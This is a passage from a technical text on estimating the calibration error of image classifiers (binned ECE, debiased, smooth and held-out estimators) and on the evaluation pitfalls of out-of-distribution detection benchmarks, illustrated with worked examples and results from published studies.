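Top calibration compares each confidence with the accuracy among all images that share it. In a test set, two images seldom get exactly the same confidence unless it rounds to 1. Researchers therefore estimate calibration error by pooling images with similar confidences, and the estimate depends on how they pool them.

### The binned estimate

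The expected calibration error (ECE) pools images into bins. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, follow the version that Guo and colleagues used:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $B$ bins of equal width, often 15.
2. Put each test image into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin $b$, compute the average confidence and the accuracy.
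4. Average the absolute gaps between the two, weighting each bin by its number of images $n_b$.

With $N$ test images,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

A reliability diagram plots the results of the third step, with confidence on the horizontal axis and a bar for the accuracy in each bin. The bars of a calibrated model end near the diagonal. Bars that end below it indicate overconfidence, and bars that end above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many images each bin contains, so a large gap between a bar and the diagonal may come from only a few images.

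The table applies the steps to the ten invented predictions, first with five bins and then with ten. It leaves out the empty bins.

| Bins | Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| | 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| | 0.8 to 1 | 6 | 0.940 | 0.83 | 0.064 |
| Ten | 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
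| | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.070 |
| | 0.7 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.020 |
| | 0.8 to 0.9 | 2 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.025 |
| | 0.9 to 1 | 4 | 0.973 | 0.75 | 0.089 |

The ECE is 0.129 with five bins and 0.219 with ten, for the same predictions.

For these values, a confidence that falls exactly on a bin edge goes into the lower bin. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) puts it into the upper bin, which would leave the five-bin value unchanged but raise the ten-bin value to 0.279. Real confidences rarely fall on an edge, so the convention matters less on a large test set.

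### Cancellation and noise

Splitting a bin cannot lower the ECE of a given set of predictions. With five bins, the wrong prediction with confidence 0.70 and the right one with confidence 0.80 share a bin, so the second's underconfidence offsets part of the first's overconfidence. With ten bins, they are in separate bins and both count in full. A single bin for all ten predictions gives an ECE of 0.129, the difference between the average confidence of 0.829 and the accuracy of 0.70. If each prediction has its own bin, the ECE is 0.315.

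Nixon and colleagues give a more extreme example of cancellation. A model makes 450 predictions with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all correct. With ten bins, all 1,000 fall between 0.5 and 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is only 0.003. With 20 bins, an edge at 0.55 separates the two groups, so the ECE rises to 0.465.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned calibration error is never higher than the true one, because averaging within a bin lets gaps of opposite sign cancel. They also prove that for any choice of bins there is a data distribution for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an experiment, they recalibrated a VGG16 network on 20,000 ImageNet images, used 5,000 more to choose bins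 with equal numbers of images, and measured the error on another 25,000. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. They found a similar increase on CIFAR-10.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy look like miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence near $c$ on the $n_b$ images in a bin. The accuracy in that bin still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n_b}$. For a roughly normal variable, the average absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. If the $N$ images are spread equally over $B$ bins, then $n_b = N/B$ and

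$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{B\,c(1-c)}{N}}$$

The noise floor is the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model on a finite test set. With confidence near 0.95 and 10,000 images, it is about 0.007 for 15 bins and 0.017 for 100 bins. With only 1,000 images and 15 bins, it is 0.021. With 10,000 images and 15 bins, the calibrated model's ECE has a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so an ECE of 0.010 would be good evidence of miscalibration, but 0.008 would not.

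The floor is lower when most confidences are close to 1, because whether those predictions are correct varies less. If a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.999 on 80% of the images and 0.754 on the rest, its average confidence is still 0.95, but the floor for 15 equally filled bins falls to about 0.0035. Guo and colleagues' networks had an ECE between 0.003 and 0.009 on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling. Part of that error was therefore probably noise, and differences of a few thousandths between these networks are weak evidence of which is better calibrated.

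Simulation gives the floor for any real set of confidences. One labels each prediction right with a probability equal to its confidence, computes the ECE, and averages over many repetitions. For the ten invented predictions, the averages can be worked out exactly:

| Bins | Measured ECE | Average ECE if the model were calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.129 | 0.161 |
| Ten | 0.219 | 0.188 |
| One per prediction | 0.315 | 0.236 |

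With five bins, the measured ECE is lower than a perfectly calibrated model would get on average. Ten predictions are too few to tell whether the model is calibrated.

### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins work poorly for neural networks because most confidences are close to 1. Nixon and colleagues note that only one or two bins therefore determine most of the ECE. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel among the thousands of images in the top bin, while the lower bins may each contain only a few images. Equal-mass bins, also called adaptive bins, each contain the same number of images. For the ten predictions, five equal-mass bins give an ECE of 0.185.

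Nixon and colleagues tested how much binning choices matter. They recalibrated a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with eight methods and ranked the methods by calibration error, using 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 bins. The average correlation between rankings with different numbers of bins was 0.59 for adaptive bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins.

They also varied what the measure covers. ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. Their adaptive calibration error takes the probabilities of every class $k$ in turn, sorts them into $R$ bins with equal numbers of images, and averages all the gaps:

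$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big|\text{acc}(r,k)-\text{conf}(r,k)\big|$$

Here $\text{acc}(r,k)$ is the share of images in bin $r$ that belong to class $k$, and $\text{conf}(r,k)$ the average probability of that class.

A network with many classes gives most of them almost no probability. With 15 bins per class on CIFAR-100, each bin has 667 images, but only 100 test images belong to the class. Most bins therefore contain probabilities close to zero, with tiny gaps that lower the average. The thresholded version discards probabilities below a limit such as 0.01, but on easy data this can discard too many. On the MNIST training images, so few small values were left that even the lowest bin often started at 0.99 or higher.

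The choice of measure changed which correction appeared best. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling ranked first of the eight methods by ECE, but third when ECE was computed separately for each class (per-class ECE). Histogram binning fitted to each class rose from sixth to first. Histogram binning, like the quantile binning described earlier, outputs observed frequencies, so it directly minimises the quantity that binned measures estimate. Ordinary histogram binning reduced ECE by 71%, from 0.0245 to 0.0070, but per-class ECE by only 30%, from 0.0301 to 0.0212.

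Nixon and colleagues also trained ten models of the same architecture on each dataset and checked whether different calibration measures ranked them alike. Among measures with equal-width bins, the average rank correlation was 0.58 on CIFAR-10, 0.29 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.16 on MNIST. With adaptive bins, the correlations were slightly lower, at 0.51, 0.21 and 0.12. The low agreement on MNIST may mean that the models differed in calibration by less than the noise in the estimates. Measures that cover different probabilities can also rank models differently without being wrong, because a model can be calibrated on its top predictions without being calibrated on every class.

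Ashukha and colleagues found that the thresholded adaptive error does not settle such comparisons either. They computed it for several kinds of ensembles of VGG16 networks on CIFAR-100, each at its best temperature, and the ranking changed with both the threshold and the number of bins. They consider the measure useful for examining one model but unreliable for comparing models, because its bias can differ from one model to the next.

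Theory gives some guidance on the number of bins. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the two errors separately for two-class problems. They assume that the true frequency changes by at most $L$ times any change in the predicted probability. For equal-width bins, the average gap between ECE and the true calibration error is then at most

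$$\underbrace{\frac{1+L}{B}}_{\text{binning}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{N}}}_{\text{noise}}$$

As the number of bins grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The best number of bins is proportional to $N^{1/3}$, and the bound then shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$. With eight times as many test images, the best number of bins doubles and the bound halves. The same rates hold for equal-mass bins.

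The bound's constants are too loose to choose the number of bins for a particular network. With $L=1$ and 10,000 images, the bound is lowest at 49 bins, where it is still 0.12, far above any ECE that Guo and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10. $L$ is also unknown for real networks. The analysis does show that ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average, because noise makes ECE overestimate the binned error, which underestimates the true error.

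### Subtracting the noise

The expected effect of noise is easier to remove from a squared calibration error. In each bin, chance adds the variance of the observed accuracy to the expected squared gap, and the data provide an estimate of this variance. Kumar and colleagues study an estimator from meteorology that subtracts it:

$$\widehat{\text{CE}}^2 = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left[\big(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\big)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(b)\,\big(1-\text{acc}(b)\big)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

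Suppose a bin contains 100 images with an average confidence of 0.95, and 92 of the predictions are right. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.00090, and the correction is 0.92 × 0.08 / 99, or 0.00074. Subtracting the correction leaves only 0.00016, because a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. If 95 predictions are right, the gap is zero and the bin contributes −0.00048. Negative contributions are needed to offset the positive ones that chance produces in other bins.

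Kumar and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of images proportional to $B$ to get within 50% of the squared error, while the corrected one needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{B}$. They tested this with a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, using 3,000 test images to recalibrate it and the other 7,000 to measure its error. They then drew 1,000 samples of each size from the 7,000 and compared the estimates with the error on the full 7,000. The corrected estimates were much closer, especially with small samples or 100 bins per class.

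The correction does not address cancellation within bins. The theorem covers models that can output only $B$ different values, where this cancellation does not occur. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose changing the model as well. Their method fits a smooth correction, sorts the corrected outputs into equally filled bins, and replaces each output with the average of its bin. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images for recalibration and 100 bins per class, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning, which averages the labels in each bin. These labels are noisier than the corrected outputs.

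To judge an estimator, researchers need data whose true calibration error is known, which real test sets cannot provide. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated such data. Using the published outputs of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they fitted one curve to the distribution of each network's confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. The two curves determine the true calibration error and can be used to generate any number of artificial test sets. The researchers calculated an estimator's bias by subtracting the true error from its average estimate over 1,000 of these sets.

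Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tested. The advantage was larger on CIFAR, where confidences are concentrated near 1, than on ImageNet. They also proposed an estimator that sets the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. For the ten predictions, it stops at two, because with three bins the middle one is more accurate than the top one. This sweep estimator's average absolute bias was about 30% lower than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins, but the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models.

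The simulation somewhat favours the sweep estimator because all the fitted accuracy curves rise with confidence, as the estimator assumes. Roelofs and colleagues argue that training on the log loss should produce rising curves and that observed dips are mostly noise. A network that is less accurate at high confidence than at moderate confidence would violate the estimator's assumption.

Biased estimates can also lead to choosing the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, on each of the ten networks. They used their fitted curves to estimate which method gave the lowest true calibration error. Selecting by the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins led to the same choice for three networks, and selecting by the sweep estimator did so for seven.

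In simulations that allowed a 5% rate of false alarms, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 test images. With fewer than 500 images, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. The simulations spread the confidences evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the noise nearly twice as large as at a confidence of 0.95. A CIFAR-10 test should therefore need fewer images to detect the same error, but corrected networks have calibration errors well below 2%, which take more images to detect.

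### Smoothing and the distance from calibration

Bins have sharp edges, so tiny changes in the predictions can change ECE drastically. Suppose a two-class model gives the first class a probability of 0.5 for every image, and half the images belong to it. The model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the probability then changes to 0.501 for images of the first class and 0.499 for the others. With five bins, both values fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and the ECE is still zero. With ten bins, an edge at 0.5 separates them, and the ECE is 0.499. The true calibration error has also jumped to 0.499, so the jump in ECE is not a fault of the estimate.

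*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) instead measures how far the predictions are from those of the nearest calibrated model. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001, since moving every probability by that amount restores calibration. If one has to use bins, the paper recommends adding the bin width to ECE. Replacing every prediction with the observed frequency in its bin makes the model calibrated and changes the predictions on average by no more than the binned error plus the bin width, so this sum is an upper bound on the distance. With 15 bins, the width adds 0.067, which is more than the ECE of any of the CIFAR-10 networks before correction, so the bound is too coarse to compare good classifiers.

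A second measure in the paper, smooth calibration error, has no bins. It is the largest average of $w(f)(y-f)$ that any allowed weight function $w$ can give, where $f$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 or 0. The weights must lie between −1 and 1 and may change no faster than $f$, so they can differ by at most 0.002 between 0.499 and 0.501. This gives the example an error of about 0.0005. Kernel calibration error uses a different family of smooth weight functions.

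Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, turns this idea into a practical estimator. For each image it takes the residual $y_i - f_i$, spreads it over nearby confidences with a bell-shaped kernel $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$, and adds up what remains after neighbouring residuals have cancelled:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t-f_i)\,(y_i-f_i)\right| dt$$

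The kernel reflects at 0 and 1 so that no residual is spread outside that range. A very wide kernel acts like a single bin, and a very narrow one like a separate bin for each prediction, so the estimated error for the ten predictions is between 0.129 and 0.315 at any width. The method sets the width so that $\sigma$ equals the resulting error, which a short search can find. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), this leaves the user no setting to choose, and resampling the test images gives an interval for the result.

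Kernel regression smooths the labels instead of the residuals. For each image, it estimates the accuracy at that confidence by averaging the outcomes of the other images, with more weight on those with similar confidences. It then averages the gaps between confidence and estimated accuracy. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) extends this to whole probability vectors with a Dirichlet kernel, which is designed for positive numbers that sum to one. This kernel can estimate full calibration, for which bins are impractical because dividing each of ten probabilities into even ten ranges produces an enormous number of cells. In the paper's own comparison, the kernel estimates closely matched binned ones.

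Using a kernel avoids choosing bins but requires choosing a width. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) concludes that its own method also requires choosing a width. The method adds random noise to the logits so that the calibration error changes smoothly with the predictions. Wider noise makes the smoothed error easier to estimate from few images but moves it further from the original calibration error.

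### V-ECE: measuring the error on held-out predictions

Binned ECE can also be interpreted as a recalibration method. The accuracy in each bin is the corrected confidence, and ECE is the average distance between the original and corrected values. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* builds on this interpretation, in which any recalibration method fitted to the test set gives an estimate of calibration error. However, the correction also fits noise in the test labels, which increases the estimated error.

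Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid this by fitting the correction on some test images and evaluating it on others. Their starting point is that a model's calibration error equals the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower its loss:

$$\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(f)\big] - \min_g \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(g(f))\big]$$

With the Brier score as the loss, this is the calibration term of the decomposition given earlier, which is a squared error. No single proper scoring rule gives the absolute error that ECE estimates. Berta and colleagues get around this by letting the loss depend on the original prediction. Applied to right and wrong predictions, the procedure is simple:

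1. Divide the test set at random into five parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit a recalibrator $\hat g$ on the other four, with the confidences as inputs and the outcomes, right or wrong, as targets.
3. For each image in the part set aside, let $s_i$ be 1 if $\hat g$ raises its confidence, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.
4. Repeat for the other parts, and average over all images:

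$$\widehat{\text{CE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.9 on many images and is right on 80% of them. A recalibrator that lowers these confidences gives each image a contribution of $0.9 - y_i$, which averages 0.1, the true gap. The contribution is the same whether the recalibrator lowers them to 0.85 or 0.7. A recalibrator that wrongly raises them gives an average of −0.1.

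A recalibrator that shifts predictions in the wrong direction can only lower the expected estimate, because it has not seen the outcomes used to evaluate it and so cannot have fitted their noise. On average, the estimate is therefore no higher than the true error, although chance can push an individual estimate above it. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected estimate is zero whatever the recalibrator does, so noise does not bias the estimate upward unless negative estimates are set to zero.

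The ten predictions illustrate the difference from ECE. We split them into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, and the recalibrator for each half outputs the accuracy of the other half. The even-numbered predictions are 60% accurate, and using 0.6 on the odd-numbered ones gives contributions that sum to 0.66. The odd-numbered predictions are 80% accurate, and using 0.8 on the even-numbered ones gives contributions that sum to −1.47. Averaging over all ten predictions gives an estimate of −0.081. A calibration error cannot be negative, so the method returns zero, which means these data provide no evidence of miscalibration.

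Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator of the absolute error exists, even for a model that always outputs 0.5. The expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in the true frequency $\theta$. Polynomials are smooth, so it cannot equal the calibration error, $|\theta - 0.5|$, for every $\theta$, because that function has a corner at 0.5.

The bound is tighter when the recalibrator finds the right direction more often. The default recalibrator fits a temperature, then corrects the remaining miscalibration with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. On a laptop, it takes 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions with two classes and 2.6 seconds with more than two.

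To test the estimator, Berta and colleagues used 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers from the CalArena benchmark. These work on tables of data, not images. For each classifier, a separate model learned the relation between predicted probabilities and real outcomes. Berta and colleagues then treated this relation as the truth and drew new labels from it three times. They compared 17 two-class estimators, including several versions of V-ECE with different recalibrators. The table gives results for the absolute calibration error from the paper's appendix, whose figures differ in places from the main text:

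| Estimator | Total absolute error, relative to the total true value | Median ratio of estimate to truth | Estimates above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, default | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
| V-ECE with beta calibration | 22% | 0.84 | 24% |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| Smooth ECE | 37% | 1.43 | 87% |
| Kernel regression | 88% | 2.20 | 97% |

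Beta calibration corrects confidences using only three parameters. Its success is consistent with the theory, in which a crude recalibrator is enough if it moves confidences in the right direction.

V-ECE's advantage is less clear for the squared error. According to the main text, V-ECE is significantly more accurate than the debiased binned estimator, but the appendix reports no significant difference. V-ECE's median estimate was 48% of the true squared error, compared with 97% for the debiased estimator. Estimating a squared error requires the size of each gap as well as its direction.

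The five multiclass estimators measured the error of the whole probability vector. The default V-ECE was the most accurate, with a total absolute error of 26%. The Dirichlet kernel method had a total absolute error of 111% and overestimated the error in 98% of cases. The other three were versions of V-ECE with simpler recalibrators, so the comparison includes only one earlier method.

Binned estimates were still better for ranking two-class models. Within each dataset, the rank correlation between estimated and true absolute error was 0.79 for ECE with equal-width bins and 0.66 for the default V-ECE. If noise raises the ECE of every model by a similar amount, the models' order stays the same. With more than two classes, V-ECE ranked the models best. The study does not include the sweep estimator, and its results may not carry over unchanged to CIFAR networks, whose confidences are concentrated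 near 1.

### Low calibration error from uninformative confidences

The model that always outputs the class frequencies is calibrated, but its low accuracy gives it away. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, describe an equally trivial correction that accuracy cannot expose. It keeps the predicted classes but replaces every confidence with the network's accuracy on held-out images. They applied it to a vision transformer on ImageNet, using 10,000 images to fit the corrections and 40,000 to test them:

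| Confidences | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Same value for every image | 85.1% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence has by far the lowest ECE and leaves accuracy unchanged, so it would look like the best method in a paper that reports only these two numbers. Its smooth ECE is also 0.18%. But its log loss and Brier score are both worse than before any correction.

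The same trick would work on CIFAR-10. If a network's accuracy were 94%, and we estimated it on 5,000 held-out images and used the estimate as the confidence for all 10,000 test images, the ECE would average about 0.003. This equals the best result Guo and colleagues obtained with temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, but the network could no longer rank its predictions for rejection because they would all have the same confidence.

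Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential papers report mainly accuracy and ECE. They recommend that new studies always report a proper scoring rule as well, though they do not dispute the earlier papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed. They also recommend matching the calibration measure to the scoring rule, such as squared calibration error with the Brier score, so that readers can see how much of a change in the score comes from calibration. If a classifier will reject predictions, the study should also report error AUROC or a rejection curve.

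Reports of ECE should include the number and type of bins, the number of test images, and the ECE that a calibrated model with the same confidences would get. On CIFAR-10, an ECE of 0.006 with 15 bins can mean slight miscalibration or none, and readers can judge which is more likely only by comparing it with the calibrated model's ECE.

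## Detecting images that come from another dataset

Every image in an ordinary test set belongs to one of the classifier's classes, so rejection curves and calibration error usually don't measure how the classifier handles images that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection adds such images and checks whether their uncertainty scores are higher than those of the ordinary test images.

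### The protocol and its measures

The test has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10. This is the in-distribution dataset.
2. Compute the uncertainty score of every image in its test set.
3. Compute the score of every image in a second dataset with different classes, the out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset.
4. Measure how well the score separates the two groups.

Detection AUROC works like error AUROC, but with OOD images in place of wrong predictions. It is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting as half. The other common measures need a score threshold. The detector flags images that score above it as OOD and accepts the rest.

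The invented example below has 100 images of each kind. Images in the same row have the same score.

| Uncertainty score | In-distribution images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 70 |

The score correctly orders 8,250 of the 10,000 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution image and ties on 1,200. Each tie counts as half, so the detection AUROC is 0.885.

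FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and it depends on which group counts as positive. If OOD images are positive, the detector must flag 95 of the 100 OOD images. To do so, it has to flag every image that scores 0.20 or higher, including 60 in-distribution images, so FPR95 is 60%. If in-distribution images are positive, the detector must accept 95 of the 100 in-distribution images. To do so, it has to accept every image that scores 0.40 or lower, including 30 OOD images, so FPR95 is 30%. Papers use both conventions, so a reader needs to check which one each paper uses before comparing their FPR95 values.

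The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages precision, as defined earlier for rejection curves, over all levels of recall. AUPR depends on the choice of positive class and also on the sizes of the two groups. The table compares the original example with one that has ten times as many OOD images and the same distribution of scores:

| Measure | 100 OOD images, OOD positive | 100 OOD images, in-distribution positive | 1,000 OOD images, OOD positive | 1,000 OOD images, in-distribution positive |
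|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| FPR95 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| AUPR | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| AUPR of a random score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and the 26,032 of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a random score has an AUPR of 0.72 if the OOD images are positive. Because this baseline depends on which images count as positive, Hendrycks and Gimpel report the AUPR for both choices, each next to the value for a random score.

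### When OOD images are rare

The fraction of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD images are, although AUROC and FPR95 do not. Suppose a detector flags 5% of in-distribution images and 60% of OOD images. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, about 92% of its alarms are correct. If only 100 of 10,000 images are OOD, it flags 60 of them and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 11% of its alarms are correct.

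In general, if a share $\pi$ of the images is OOD and the detector flags a share $t$ of OOD images and a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 1% of images are OOD and a detector catches 60% of them, it can flag only 0.6% of the in-distribution images for half of its alarms to be correct. AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, most of them far higher than 0.6%, so two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly at the low rates that matter when OOD images are rare.

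### The softmax baseline and the usual pairs

According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Earlier work on deep classifiers had often used poor or proprietary data, so they reused existing public datasets as OOD images. Their score was one minus the softmax confidence, which is still the standard baseline. The table gives their image results:

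| Trained on | OOD images | Detection AUROC | Average confidence on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot, handwritten characters | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST, characters in printed typefaces | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 0.95 | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 0.99 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN, photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
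| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN, photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |

The MNIST classifier's confidence averaged 86% on Omniglot characters, but it was usually higher on digits, so confidence still separated the two well. Images that look less like the training data to a person were not always easier to detect. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, noise was harder to detect than photographs of scenes. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, which ranks images exactly as entropy does, and its results closely tracked those of confidence.

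Later papers settled on a few standard pairs of datasets. Valdenegro-Toro lists MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 among the common ones. Another option is to leave some classes out of the training set and use their images as OOD examples.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters each image before classifying it, in a way that tends to raise confidence more for in-distribution images than for OOD images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, ODIN reduced the reported share of OOD images missed from 34.7% to 4.3%. Later work found several faults in the tests that produced results like this.

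### Classes that appear in both datasets

Many papers used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, as OOD images for CIFAR-10. Its classes include golden retrievers, Chihuahuas and Persian cats, which a CIFAR-10 classifier should recognise as dogs and cats. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched for such overlaps by first picking out whole classes that belong to a CIFAR-10 class, then individual images that showed a CIFAR-10 object under another label. They found 1,207 overlapping images among the 10,000 test images of Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 among the 36,500 of Places365, a dataset of scenes. For CIFAR-100, they found 2,502 and 2,727, respectively.

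The overlap lowers the AUROC of detectors that recognise what an image shows. Suppose a detector scores the overlapping images like CIFAR-10 images and gives every other Tiny ImageNet image a higher score. If the overlapping images count as OOD and make up a share $c$ of the OOD dataset, the detector's AUROC is $1 - c/2$, or 0.94 for Tiny ImageNet. A detector that only recognised which dataset an image came from would get 1.

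Yang and colleagues moved the overlapping images to the in-distribution side and retested published networks. ODIN's FPR95, with in-distribution images as positive, rose from 0.46% to 55%. Most of this rise follows from the requirement to accept 95% of in-distribution images. There are now 11,207 of these, including 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet, so a detector must accept at least 647 (54%) of the 1,207 even if it accepts all 10,000 others. If it cannot tell the 1,207 from the remaining Tiny ImageNet images, it will accept about 54% of the remaining images too.

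The fall in ODIN's AUROC from 0.998 to 0.888 is harder to explain. Moving the images alone could have lowered it only to about 0.89, even if ODIN had ranked every moved image above all the remaining OOD images. The two tests therefore probably also differed in some other way, such as how the Tiny ImageNet images had been resized.

Overlap also occurs outside CIFAR. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) cites Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that more than half the images in some OOD test sets for ImageNet showed objects from ImageNet classes. It also cites a finding that tests with left-out classes, including those on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, can fail when the left-out class closely resembles the remaining ones.

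Removing shared classes still leaves the question of how different a class must be to count as OOD. For example, CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 leaves out, but CIFAR-10's training images don't teach a classifier that a pickup is not a truck. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a classifier can detect only the kinds of differences that separate its own classes, and that it is therefore inappropriate to treat an unseen dog breed as OOD for CIFAR-10.

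They tested this on ImageNet by training one network with 100 dog breeds as separate classes and another with the same breeds merged into a single dog class alongside 99 other classes. When they showed both networks 26 unseen breeds, softmax confidence detected them with an AUROC of 0.74 in the first network and 0.51 in the second. ODIN and a nearest-neighbour score did no better than 0.53 in the second. The experiment supports their argument better than their proof for nonlinear networks does, because the proof assumes independent inputs and other conditions that real images do not meet.

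### Differences unrelated to content

Datasets also differ in cropping, compression, resizing and colour, and a score can separate them by these differences even if it doesn't respond to unfamiliar objects. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) excludes the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN from the ODIN experiments, because resizing left obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

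A method that ignores class labels can detect OOD images better than softmax confidence does when those images look different enough from the in-distribution ones. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 35 methods, includes DRÆM, an anomaly detector tested mainly on scratches and other flaws in industrial products, which treats all in-distribution images as one group. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, DRÆM had an average AUROC of 0.854 on OOD datasets that look plainly different, against 0.776 for softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, whose images look more like those of CIFAR-100, DRÆM averaged 0.727, against 0.801 for softmax confidence.

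### Settings tuned on the test images

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as ODIN's temperature and how much it changes the image. Zhang and colleagues list ODIN among several methods whose settings were originally tuned on test images from the OOD dataset. The resulting figures are too optimistic, because in practice nobody knows in advance which OOD images a classifier will receive.

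Some methods also train on OOD images. Outlier exposure, for instance, trains the network to give every class equal probability on a large set of extra images. If these images share classes with the OOD test set, the test becomes ordinary supervised classification. Pretraining can have a similar effect. *ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that pretrained models may already have seen images like those in the OOD test set, which inflates their results.

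### Conclusions from a single pair

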